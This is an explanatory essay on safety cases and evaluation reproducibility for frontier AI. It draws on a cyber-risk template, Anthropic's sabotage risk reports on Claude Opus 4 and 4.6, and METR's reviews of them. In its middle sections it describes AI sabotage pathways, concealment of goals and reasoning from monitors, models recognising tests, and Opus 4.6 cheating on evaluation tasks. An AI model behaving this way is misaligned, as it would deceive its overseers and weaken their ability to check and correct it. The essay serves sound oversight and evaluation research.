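# Quantitative and narrative safety cases for AI systems, and the reproducibility of evaluation results

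## What a safety case is and who relies on it

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Companies that run hazardous installations, such as nuclear power stations and oil platforms, have written safety cases for decades, usually because the law requires it. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and several AI companies have tried to apply the practice to frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. The developer has to explain why the available test results and safeguards justify releasing a particular model. Much of the evidence comes from tests, and AI models' scores often change when someone else runs the same test. Readers deciding how far to trust a safety case therefore need to check both its reasoning and its measurements.

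### The parts of a safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) name four components of a safety case in *Safety cases for frontier AI*: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is stated as a top claim, such as "the system does not pose unacceptable risk", which is too broad to test directly. The developer therefore breaks it into sub-claims, and those into narrower ones, until each is specific enough to assess with a test or a document. An argument explains why the broader claim is true if all its sub-claims are true, or why a particular test result is relevant to a real danger. Evidence can be a test score, an expert's judgement, a mathematical proof or an operating record.

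The scope, or context, of a safety case specifies which model it covers, with which safeguards, for which users and for how long. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software tools around the model, and must prepare a new case once that allowance runs out.

A safety case must show that a system's remaining risk is acceptable, which a collection of test reports or a checklist of good practice does not do. A developer can follow every recommended procedure and still release a dangerous system. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. They look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the reasoning.

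### Where the practice comes from

British industry adopted safety cases largely in response to disasters. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviews six industries and traces the nuclear requirement to the Windscale fire of 1957, which led to a licensing law in 1959 and a revision in 1965. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and 167 men died. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, endorsed safety cases, and new regulations put some of the inquiry's main recommendations into law, according to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Cullen held that a safety case should primarily assure the operator that its installation is safe, and only secondarily satisfy a regulator.

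In aviation, providers of air traffic services write safety cases to win approval for a new service or project, but Sujan and colleagues point out that aircraft certification does not require them and has still achieved an extremely low accident rate. They also found that industries adopted safety cases because stating the reasoning seemed plainly better than leaving it implicit. No experiment or comparison had shown that regulation through safety cases prevents more accidents than regulation without them.

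Some safety cases are bad. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006 with 14 service personnel on board, an independent review severely criticised the aircraft's safety case and found, among other things, that operators at the Nimrod's home base did not know the document existed. The record supports safety cases as a disciplined way to think about risk, but does not establish that they reduce it.

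Safety cases for AI are newer and less developed than those in fields such as aerospace. The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), since renamed the AI Security Institute, wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those of the time. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI developers tend to argue for safety only at release, on the ground that their tests found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers justify an aircraft by the decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument. The objection has merit, although some of the work on AI safety cases aims to inform release decisions and leaves earlier ones, such as whether to begin training, to later safety cases.

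### A worked example: cyber risk

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) is one of the more detailed examples for AI. It sets out how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template uses an inability argument, in which the developer tries to show that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm, even with every safeguard switched off. A developer could instead argue that safeguards contain a capable model, or that a capable model reliably behaves well. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same template and words its top claim as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk".

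The safety argument depends on two sub-claims. The first is that the system gives no uplift, in any realistic setting, to attackers who use conventional cyberattacks. The second is that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, meaning attacks that AI makes possible and that do not resemble known ones.

Uplift has a definite meaning here. Goemans and colleagues take the case of a technical non-expert who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The model uplifts that person if its help brings them to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or higher. To rule this out, the developer works through several steps:

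1. Describe the scenarios that matter, each with an attacker, a method and a target, and begin with the easiest. A model that cannot help with the easiest attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones.
2. Choose proxy tasks that stand in for the real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a system to find a hidden string of characters.
3. Estimate how well people at each skill level perform on those tasks, and set the threshold accordingly.
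4. Run the model on the tasks, with a serious effort to draw out its best performance, and show that it stays below the threshold.

No list of scenarios can cover attacks that nobody has thought of, so the second sub-claim needs different support. The developer gives evidence that it will monitor for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case when it finds them, and take the system offline quickly in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters: harm could occur before monitoring catches it, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. Feakins and colleagues add that this part of the template attaches evidence directly to the claim, with no argument in between. They are right that something is missing, because a good monitoring plan shows that the developer would probably notice a novel attack, which is weaker than showing that the system poses no risk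 of one.

The template dates from 2024, and it has since become harder to argue that a model is unable to cause harm. Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, citing a leap in hacking ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws. The developer of such a model could keep the same top claim but would have to base the argument on the model's safeguards.

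### Four parties and their decisions

In the older industries, one organisation usually runs the hazardous system and writes the case because, as *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) explains, only the operator knows the installation in enough depth. A competent and independent regulator then challenges the case and can prohibit the activity if it finds serious shortcomings. With AI, the operator's knowledge is split between two organisations, since the developer knows the model and the deployer knows the setting in which people will use it.

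The **developer** decides whether to release the model, and on what terms. Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which one team writes the case, a second team inside the company reviews it, and senior managers decide. The terms matter in the cyber example because a company can switch off a model it runs on its own servers but cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, so a safety case for a downloadable model has to cover a longer period.

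A **third-party evaluator** is an organisation outside the developer that tests models or reviews safety evidence. It has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim and how much it will vouch for. For the cyber claim, it would ask whether the proxy tasks resemble real attacks and whether the testers tried hard enough to get the model to perform well. Barrett and colleagues note that outsiders struggle to trust a developer's probability estimates when those rest on judgement that nobody else can retrace.

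The **regulator** decides whether the developer has met its legal duties, and whether to permit, restrict or stop an activity. British regulators of nuclear sites, petrochemical plants and railways have had to approve a safety case before an operator could go ahead. For AI, Buhl and colleagues also consider lighter arrangements, in which a regulator might collect safety cases only to learn what good practice looks like, or consult one after an accident to judge whether the developer was negligent.

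The **deployer**, such as a hospital or bank, puts the model to use and has to decide whether it is safe in that setting. A developer's safety case for a chat assistant is little evidence that the same model is safe with access to a bank's internal network. Some buyers already require some kind of safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence requires one for all equipment it acquires, and Sujan and colleagues reported in 2016 that English health authorities wanted a clinical safety case from both the manufacturer of health software and the organisation operating it.

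Other people depend on the result without making any of these decisions. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), a paper on models that recognise when they are being tested, lists users and the wider public, as well as purchasers and regulators, among those an overstated safety claim can harm.

### Structure, numbers and traceability

People often conflate three properties of safety cases that vary independently: whether the argument has a formal structure, whether its conclusion is a number, and whether a reader can trace its claims to the evidence.

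A developer can write the argument as ordinary prose or lay it out in a formal notation, usually a diagram of linked claims, arguments and evidence. Neither form is legally preferred. *Safety cases*, the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation publishes for its inspectors, tells them not to insist on any particular notation and to look for logical argument supported by evidence. It also reprints the safety engineer Tim Kelly's warning that elaborate diagrams can make both their makers and their readers overconfident.

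A narrative safety case supports its conclusion with reasoning in words and gives no overall probability. A quantitative one expresses the conclusion, or the confidence in it, as a number and has a method for deriving it. The cyber template is narrative, even though its tests produce scores. Goemans and colleagues put the top claim in words because they thought nobody could reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold for frontier AI, and that including one would suggest a rigour that did not exist. Buhl and colleagues do include a number in their sketch, which treats risk as unacceptable if the system's probability of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more per year. Confidence in a claim is separate from any probability the claim contains. Barrett and colleagues compare it to the track record of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine are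 right 19 times out of 20.

Traceability means that a reader can follow each claim to the exact test, model version and record that support it. A numerical safety case can still lack traceability. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), a proposal to a machine-learning conference, gives the example of a claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts. According to the paper, the typical developer withholds the prompts, omits the instructions given to the people who rated the answers, and does not explain the pass mark. An outsider therefore cannot find out what the 94% counts.

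One of the example claims given by the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is that reactor fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of radioactive material, in normal operation and in foreseeable faults. The claim contains no number, but an inspector can trace it through the argument to the engineering calculations and test results, because the operator has to make that trail clear.

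Vishwarupe and colleagues make a related distinction between descriptive claims, such as a benchmark score, and normative ones, such as "safe enough". A 94% refusal rate is descriptive, and someone still has to argue that it is high enough, and for which users.

### Repetition, reproduction and replication

If a developer reports that its model solved 12 of 40 capture-the-flag tasks and a second test gives the same result, the value of that agreement depends on who ran the second test and what they used. *Artifact Review and Badging*, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing researchers, distinguishes between these cases.

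| Term | Who runs the test | With what | In the cyber example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same team | The same setup | The developer runs the 40 tasks again on the same version of the model |
| Reproduction | A different team | The same setup | An evaluator receives the developer's tasks, software and model version and runs them |
| Replication | A different team | Its own setup | An evaluator writes its own hacking tasks and its own software for running the model |

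ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" that year to match the rest of science, so older computing papers may use the terms in the opposite sense from newer ones. Under ACM's full definitions, results must also agree "with stated precision" over multiple trials. A single rerun that gives 12 again does not meet that standard, and neither does a developer's report that leaves out the margin of error.

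A reproduced result can still measure the wrong thing. If the developer gave the model a bare prompt and no tools, an evaluator with the same files will also see weak performance. A real attacker might add a web browser, software that lets the model work through many steps, and extra training on hacking examples, and Goemans and colleagues note that such additions can raise performance dramatically. The tasks may also be poor proxies, and a developer under commercial pressure has a reason to pick ones on which its model does badly. In either case, both teams get 12 out of 40, but the claim about uplift may still be false.

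Vishwarupe and colleagues call reproducibility the standard mechanism for finding and correcting distorted measurements. This holds for errors in running or scoring a test, and access to the developer's materials lets a critic see what the developer chose, but rerunning the test unchanged will not expose a bad choice of task. They cite a study of attack success rates, the share of attempts that get past a model's safeguards, which found that differences between systems often came from how researchers measured them and had little to do with the quality of the attacks. A second team that copied those measurement choices would have reported the same differences.

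## How a written safety argument is built and reviewed

A developer builds a narrative safety case in five steps: stating the claim and its context, dividing the claim into smaller ones, attaching evidence, looking for defeaters, and revising the argument. The steps overlap because a late doubt often forces the developer to reword the original claim. The cyber risk template by Goemans and colleagues is a convenient example of all five.

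### From claim to revision

The wording of the top claim determines how much the developer has to prove. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a set of templates from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, distinguishes several forms. The developer can make an absolute claim, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose, or a marginal claim, that it is at least as safe as something else, such as the previous version. A constrained claim applies only within set limits, for example when authorised employees use the system with text from internal sources.

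For cyber risk, a marginal claim would be that the new model gives attackers no more help than the one already on the market. This is easier to support, but it won't convince anyone who doubts that the old model was safe. Lee and colleagues point out that the systems developers use for comparison have often never been formally certified.

The developer then divides the claim, and many do this in claims-argument-evidence notation, a diagram in which an argument links each claim to the smaller claims or the evidence beneath it. Suppose that a model solves 12 of 40 capture-the-flag tasks and that cybersecurity apprentices solve 20 on average. One branch of the case would run like this, from the top down:

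| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk |
| Argument | The system could add to cyber risk only by helping with conventional attacks or by making novel ones possible, so ruling out both is enough |
| Claim | The system gives a technical non-expert no uplift against critical national infrastructure |
| Argument | The tasks need the same skills as a real attack, so a model that does worse than an apprentice on them could not bring the non-expert up to apprentice level |
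| Claim | The model does worse than an apprentice on the tasks |
| Argument | The testers tried hard to raise the model's score, so a real attacker would not get much more out of it |
| Evidence | Test logs (12 of 40) and a study of apprentices (20 of 40) |

Each argument has its own line so that a reader can dispute it separately. A developer who placed the score of 12 directly under the claim of no uplift would hide the assumptions that the tasks resemble real attacks and that the testers drew out the model's best performance. Many safety engineers prefer Goal Structuring Notation, which uses goals, strategies and solutions in place of claims, arguments and evidence. About three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in that notation by 2014, according to Feakins and colleagues.

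Some steps in this branch are easier to support than others. Test logs show what the model scored, but the developer has to rely on expert judgement about whether the tasks resemble an attack on a power grid, because nobody can responsibly test this by carrying out the attack. Records of real misuse become available only after release.

A defeater can apply to any part of the branch. Half-hearted testing or unrealistic tasks would weaken the score of 12 as evidence. A security firm's report that an amateur broke into a utility with the model's help would refute the claim itself, however good the tests were. The developer can answer a defeater with new evidence, narrow the claim until the doubt no longer applies, or record it as unresolved. Some analysts also express the unresolved doubts as a probability.

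The last step, revision, never quite ends for AI. An aircraft's safety case stays largely stable until the design changes. Lee and colleagues observe that developers keep retraining AI models and adding tools to them, and that a supplier may change its model without notifying the companies that build on it. Any such change can invalidate evidence from the earlier version.

### Inability, safeguards and trustworthiness

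To argue from inability, a developer has to establish an upper limit on what the model can do. Lee and colleagues give the example claim that the system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". The evidence therefore has to include determined attempts to raise the model's score. Lee and colleagues also count trained refusals as support for this kind of claim, which seems a mistake. A model that declines to write hacking code may still be able to write it, and a user who gets around the refusal or trains it away can then use that ability.

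In an argument from safeguards, the developer accepts that the model could do serious harm. It then has to show that its controls prevent this, that nobody will modify the system to remove them, and that nobody will steal the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. Evidence comes from security audits and from red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the controls. The developer also needs records showing that the controls were switched on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had not applied its bioweapon filters to a large body of its contractors' conversations. The filters' test results, however good, were therefore no evidence about those chats.

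In a trustworthiness argument, developers argue that the model could cause harm but will not try to. This matters most for harms that the model itself would start, since when a person uses the model in a cyberattack, the intention comes from that person. Developers look for evidence in the model's behaviour in simulated scenarios, the incentives that training gave it, and studies of its internal workings. This evidence is the hardest to interpret, because a model with bad aims would have reason to behave well whenever it recognised a test.

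### The BIG argument and the CSIRO templates

Safety researchers have proposed general frameworks so that developers need not start each case from scratch. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents one recent framework, which starts from the whole system in its social setting. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, meaning that a case should weigh safety against other values such as privacy and fairness, connect the ethical, engineering and technical reasoning, and keep to established safety practice.

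Habli and colleagues' structure links four arguments: one about ethics, one about the wider system, one about any model built for a single purpose, and one about any general-purpose model. They illustrate the links with software that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. One clinical hazard is that the software recommends a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to a patient whose pressure is already high. The engineers address that hazard by penalising such recommendations in training, so a reader can trace the technical claim back to the clinical one that prompted it.

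Lee and colleagues at CSIRO reviewed 112 studies, sorted the claims, arguments and evidence they found into types, and wrote example wording for each type. They then combined the types into patterns for situations that AI developers often face, such as a model update or an evaluation with no known right answers. They tried the resulting framework on a government system for assessing tenders.

If a bank gave a chat model access to its internal network, the BIG argument would prompt the bank to ask who oversees the model, what else on the network could fail, and whether customers bear risks they never agreed to. The CSIRO templates would help the bank word a claim limited to approved tools and identify the kind of evidence that fits it.

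For general-purpose models, Habli and colleagues rely on the same early templates that others have written for frontier AI, so the hardest part of the case remains unsolved. Some of the CSIRO examples are well structured but have little substance. In one, Lee and colleagues conclude that a document-assessment system is safe because it meets its own acceptance criteria for policy, testing, access control and monitoring. That follows only if the criteria were strict enough, which would need a separate argument.

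### A company's risk report

In October 2025, Anthropic published one of the fullest narrative arguments about the safety of a real model. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* assesses the risk that Claude Opus 4 might, of its own accord, take harmful actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say they avoided the term "safety case" because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that the company had met a level set in advance. The report still argues from claims and evidence to a conclusion about safety.

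Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no probability, because its staff did not understand the possible routes to harm well enough to agree on one. The company based its conclusion on three general claims:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
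- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

The claims about unreliability and concealment are inability arguments, and the claim about goals is a trustworthiness argument. For concealment, Anthropic cited a test in which Opus 4 had to complete an ordinary task and a forbidden side task without being caught. When the model reasoned in writing before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. Anthropic admitted that its testers might have got better performance with more effort.

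Anthropic then examined nine pathways to catastrophe. For each, it estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how complex the misbehaviour would be, and rated each protection as strong, moderate or weak. In one pathway, the model would deliberately do poor work on safety research. Each act would be simple, but the model would have to repeat it very often, so Anthropic treated the evidence about the model's goals as strong protection and monitoring as weak.

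Leaking company secrets takes only one simple act. For this pathway, Anthropic rated the evidence about the model's goals as moderate and monitoring as weak. In a small test, it ran 11 scenarios where the model came across apparent serious wrongdoing, ten times each, and saw no leaks. Anthropic called this the pathway it was least able to rule out, but also the one furthest removed from direct catastrophe.

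Bowman led the work, which took six months and produced about 60 pages using information from hundreds of people, according to a summary of his talk in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). He concluded that the usual division into capability, alignment and control, which correspond roughly to inability, trustworthiness and safeguards, was inadequate for today's models. In the leak example, none of the three is strong enough alone.

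### METR's review

Anthropic asked for criticism from an internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR saw the unredacted text and could question staff. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. They accepted the claim that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, but only "mostly" agreed with the claims about concealment and goals.

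METR's main doubt was whether the model needed to reason in writing at all. METR thought training could have taught Opus 4 to pursue a bad goal, or to recognise a test, almost by instinct. Anthropic's monitors would then find nothing in the written reasoning, and its tests of the model's goals would be less reassuring than they looked. METR considered this unlikely for so limited a model. It also complained that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some pathways, such as corrupting the training data of future models. Existing systems might be able to carry these out if the company took few precautions.

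METR's review led Anthropic to revise its report. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look harmless. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and rewrote parts of the report. This was a serious error because monitoring written reasoning was important to the argument. A reviewer who saw only the finished document could not have found it.

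When METR published the review, it still warned that its current practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game them. It had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust. To check for misrepresentation, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen those answers, but it managed only one interview before publication. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into successive models, although the argument that Opus 4 resembled its predecessors depended partly on those estimates. Anthropic chose what to disclose and checked METR's text for confidential information before release, though it made no changes. A review under these conditions can reveal an honest company's mistakes, but a dishonest company could withhold damaging documents.

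Later reviews were less favourable. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the reviewers again agreed that the risk was very low, but they were "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. They suspected that the model could tell when a scenario was artificial. They also knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed. Opus 4.6 had cheated in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, against 5 for its predecessor, though METR had not checked the two models in the same way.

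METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about the model, but Anthropic did not have it when it decided to release.

METR (2026) went further on a separate Anthropic argument, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. It agreed with the conclusion but judged the company's evidence inadequate, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with only that evidence to go on. Other evidence had since appeared, including METR's own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which takes account of Anthropic's changes, gives the same verdict on the company's evidence. A safety case can therefore fail even if its conclusion is true, because readers need to know whether the argument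 would have revealed the risk if the conclusion had been false.

### Strengths and weaknesses of arguing in words

The best reason to argue in words is that some harms have no record of failures to count. When Anthropic wrote its first report, no AI model had caused a catastrophe by sabotage, so any precise probability would have been a guess. The company could still describe the steps a model would have to take to cause one, and which of those steps the model seemed unable to manage.

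A written argument also lets a critic identify which claim they dispute. METR could accept that Opus 4 was unreliable, doubt the claim that it could not conceal its aims, and explain how much that doubt mattered to the conclusion. METR would have had much less to evaluate if it had seen only a risk estimate of one in a million.

The main objection is that the developer usually knows which conclusion it wants. In 2026 Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 employees to show that Opus 4.6 could not soon stand in for a junior researcher, and reported that none of them thought it could. METR noticed that three had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have had good reasons, but METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. Following up mainly with people who gave unwelcome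 answers will also tend to move a survey's results in one direction.

A developer can also leave out a hazard, and the text may read just as well without it. METR found, for example, that Anthropic had not considered in its argument about automated research that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

The loss of an RAF Nimrod in 2006 is the standard example of a failed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft had probably caught fire when fuel touched a hot-air duct. The engineers who prepared its safety case a few years earlier should have identified that danger but did not. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. Habli and colleagues cite the review as evidence that safety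 cases can become a bureaucratic exercise when their writers do not think seriously about risk.

Assigning probabilities would not have been enough to save the Nimrod, because engineers can't assign a probability to a hazard that is missing from their list. They needed a more thorough search for hazards and a reviewer who doubted that the aircraft was safe. METR brought some of that doubt to Anthropic's safety argument, but it was reviewing an argument the company had already written, so it largely worked from the company's own list of pathways.

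### What AI developers left out of safety engineering

The search for hazards is central to the criticism by Feakins and colleagues, one of whom, Ibrahim Habli, also led the work on the BIG argument. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their long use in nuclear power, aviation and similar industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this history is no reason to trust an AI safety case if the researchers adopt the name without the methods.

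They want developers to start listing the events that could cause harm at the design stage. Developers would keep the list in a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and the measures against it. They would then reduce each risk until reducing it further would take money, time and effort grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a standard that British regulators call "as low as reasonably practicable". A named person would decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

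Feakins and colleagues sketch how this might work for a model that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The model learns about weapons from its training text, and developers cannot remove every relevant passage. They therefore train it to refuse harmful requests. Because refusal training is imperfect, they also train it to reason about safety rules, and they document each decision. Feakins and colleagues do not estimate how much risk each step removes, which the person accepting the remaining risk would surely want to know.

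The researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticise had anticipated part of the objection. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Clymer and colleagues, in an influential 2024 paper, suggested adapting their own framework to decisions about whether to continue training. Hilton and colleagues at AISI discussed steps during development in 2025. Feakins and colleagues find both treatments too brief. They also object that Hilton and colleagues would write a separate safety case for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect all the others.

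Lee and colleagues emphasise that AI developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it. Because AI developers often do not know what a design will do, as aircraft engineers do, a safety argument for an AI model has to rely more on tests of the finished product than one in aerospace does. This limits how far the older methods can transfer, but developers should still explain the choices they made in training.

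Feakins and colleagues are less convincing on risk cases, documents that argue a system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues proposed that reviewers read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither point is a strong objection to using both. A separate team paid to argue that the model is dangerous would directly counter confirmation bias and could add hazards that the developer had left out.

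Anthropic has since begun to argue partly from its development decisions. For Opus 4.6, it added a claim that its training practices were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. METR objected that Anthropic had focused on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although bad goals could also come from the text a model first learns from or the examples it later imitates. Anthropic revised its report, and METR withdrew the objection.

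## Tracing a claim back to its evidence

METR could question Anthropic's staff when the written argument left something out. Most readers have only the published document, so they can't check a claim unless the developer recorded exactly which test produced the result.

Suppose the developer in the cyber example writes that its model does worse than a cybersecurity apprentice on hacking tasks. The evidence is a score of 12 out of 40, against an average of 20 for apprentices. To trace that sentence back to the test, a reader needs five records:

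| Record | What it contains | The problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The exact version of the model, and which safeguards were on | The score may belong to a different model from the one on sale |
| Prompt set | The 40 tasks, and how the testers chose them | The testers may have picked the hardest tasks from a longer list |
| Harness | The instructions, tools, time limits and number of attempts | A weak model looks the same as a half-hearted test |
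| Scoring rule | What counts as solving a task, and whether the score is an average or the best attempt | The 12 could be a typical result or a lucky one |
| Logs | A transcript and result for every attempt | Nobody can recount the 12 |

The developer needs similar records for the apprentices, including how it recruited them and how much time they had. The reader also needs to know why 20 is the right threshold, and whether the developer chose it before seeing the model's score.

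### The STREAM standard and how reports measure up

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting one kind of test: benchmarks of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

1. **Threat relevance.** The developer explains which danger the test concerns and which scores would rule a capability in or out, and gives an example question.
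2. **Test construction and grading.** It states the number and type of questions and who graded the answers. If a model did the grading, the developer states whether anyone checked its grades.
3. **Elicitation.** It identifies the version tested, the safeguards that were active, and the methods the testers used to draw out the model's best performance.
4. **Performance.** It gives the scores with a margin of error and the number of runs.
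5. **Baselines.** It compares the model with human experts, or explains why it did not.
6. **Interpretation.** It states its conclusion, what evidence would have changed that conclusion, and how long staff had to consider the results before release.

A reviewer gives one point for each criterion the developer meets, half a point for partial compliance and nothing otherwise. The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. A developer may leave out dangerous details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and that body vouches for them. A developer that tested only an earlier version has to estimate how much that version's abilities differ from the released model's.

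STREAM grades reporting, not safety, so a developer could earn full marks for a badly designed test by describing it completely. The criteria do not require logs or code, so even a perfect score does not guarantee that an outsider could recalculate the result.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to three reports published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were at best partly met. No report met the other seven.

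Individual tests did worse. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. None of the three companies gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have led it to the opposite conclusion. The lack of a full account of elicitation is the most serious of these gaps for an inability argument.

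The scoring rule can affect whether one model appears better than another. The Virology Capabilities Test asks a model to solve problems with laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models in a harder format where they had to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation on the format only afterwards, but someone reading OpenAI's report would reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this work.

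Reed and colleagues all helped to write STREAM, and some of their judgements are debatable, though they invited the companies to object before finalising them. They looked at only three reports. Their impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time.

### The claim inventory and the scope statement

Developers often make several safety claims in one document, supported by different amounts of evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, to require authors to list each claim separately in a claim inventory. For each one, authors would identify the records needed to check it and state whether these are open to the public, to confidential reviewers or to nobody outside. They would also list any uncertainty from restricted access or from changes to the model since the test.

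Each claim would come with a scope statement in four parts:

- **System:** which version the authors tested, such as a launch candidate, a version with its refusals relaxed, or the one customers use.
- **Environment:** whether they tested it offline, in live use, or in a protected copy of the live system.
- **Components:** which parts of the process were present, such as elicitation, scoring, monitoring and referral to a human.
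- **Uncertainty:** how real use might differ from the test, how often the grader errs, and whether the model may have recognised the test.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with an invented paper about a model called Frontier-7B. The paper's title says that refusal training reduces the model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to below a critical threshold. The main claim is that the model stayed below the threshold on 2,400 prompts. According to the paper's scope statement, the authors tested a launch candidate offline, with its refusals relaxed and every safeguard off. They prompted it directly, without software that would let it work through many steps, and did not estimate the grader's error rate.

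This record shows only that one version of the model, prompted in a simple way, stayed below the threshold on these prompts according to this grader. It does not show that the model would stay below the threshold with better tools, or that the released version would behave the same way. Turning the safeguards off was sensible, because an attacker might get around them.

It also does not support the paper's title, because Vishwarupe and colleagues relaxed the refusals for the main test and did not compare the model with one that lacked the training. Their second claim is that the refusal rate on a public set of prompts rose from 71% before the training to 94% after it. (They write that training "reduces" the rate, which must be a slip.) But a model that refuses more often may still give just as much help when it does answer. They offer the third claim, that 90 days of monitoring found no escalation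 in incidents, only as context.

The grader's errors could overturn the main claim. The scope statement gives no error rate, but the imagined review panel notes that the grader disagreed with most human judges on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample. At that rate, about 192 of the 2,400 grades would be wrong. Suppose the threshold were 480 dangerous answers and the grader had found 360. If every error were a missed dangerous answer, the true total would be 552, above the threshold. If the grader had found only 240, the total would be 432 in the worst case, and the claim would still hold.

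Vishwarupe and colleagues give neither the score nor the threshold, so a reader cannot tell which case applies. The imagined panel had both and could have done this calculation, but it listed the error rate as a caveat and called the claim adequately supported within its scope, which seems generous.

### Are the most important claims the hardest to check?

In most of machine learning, researchers expect more disclosure for more consequential claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that in frontier AI safety the relationship is often reversed, and call this the "evidential inversion". They rate five kinds of claim:

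| Kind of claim | Consequence | How far outsiders can reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary result, such as image recognition | Low to moderate | High: code, model and fixed test are available |
| Capability benchmark | Moderate | Moderate: prompts are often public |
| Safety evaluation, such as a refusal rate | High | Low: a summary figure only |
| Red-team summary, such as "no weapons uplift" | Very high | Minimal: a description without the protocol |
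| Overall conclusion about risk to society | Decisive for governance | Near zero: no traceable method |

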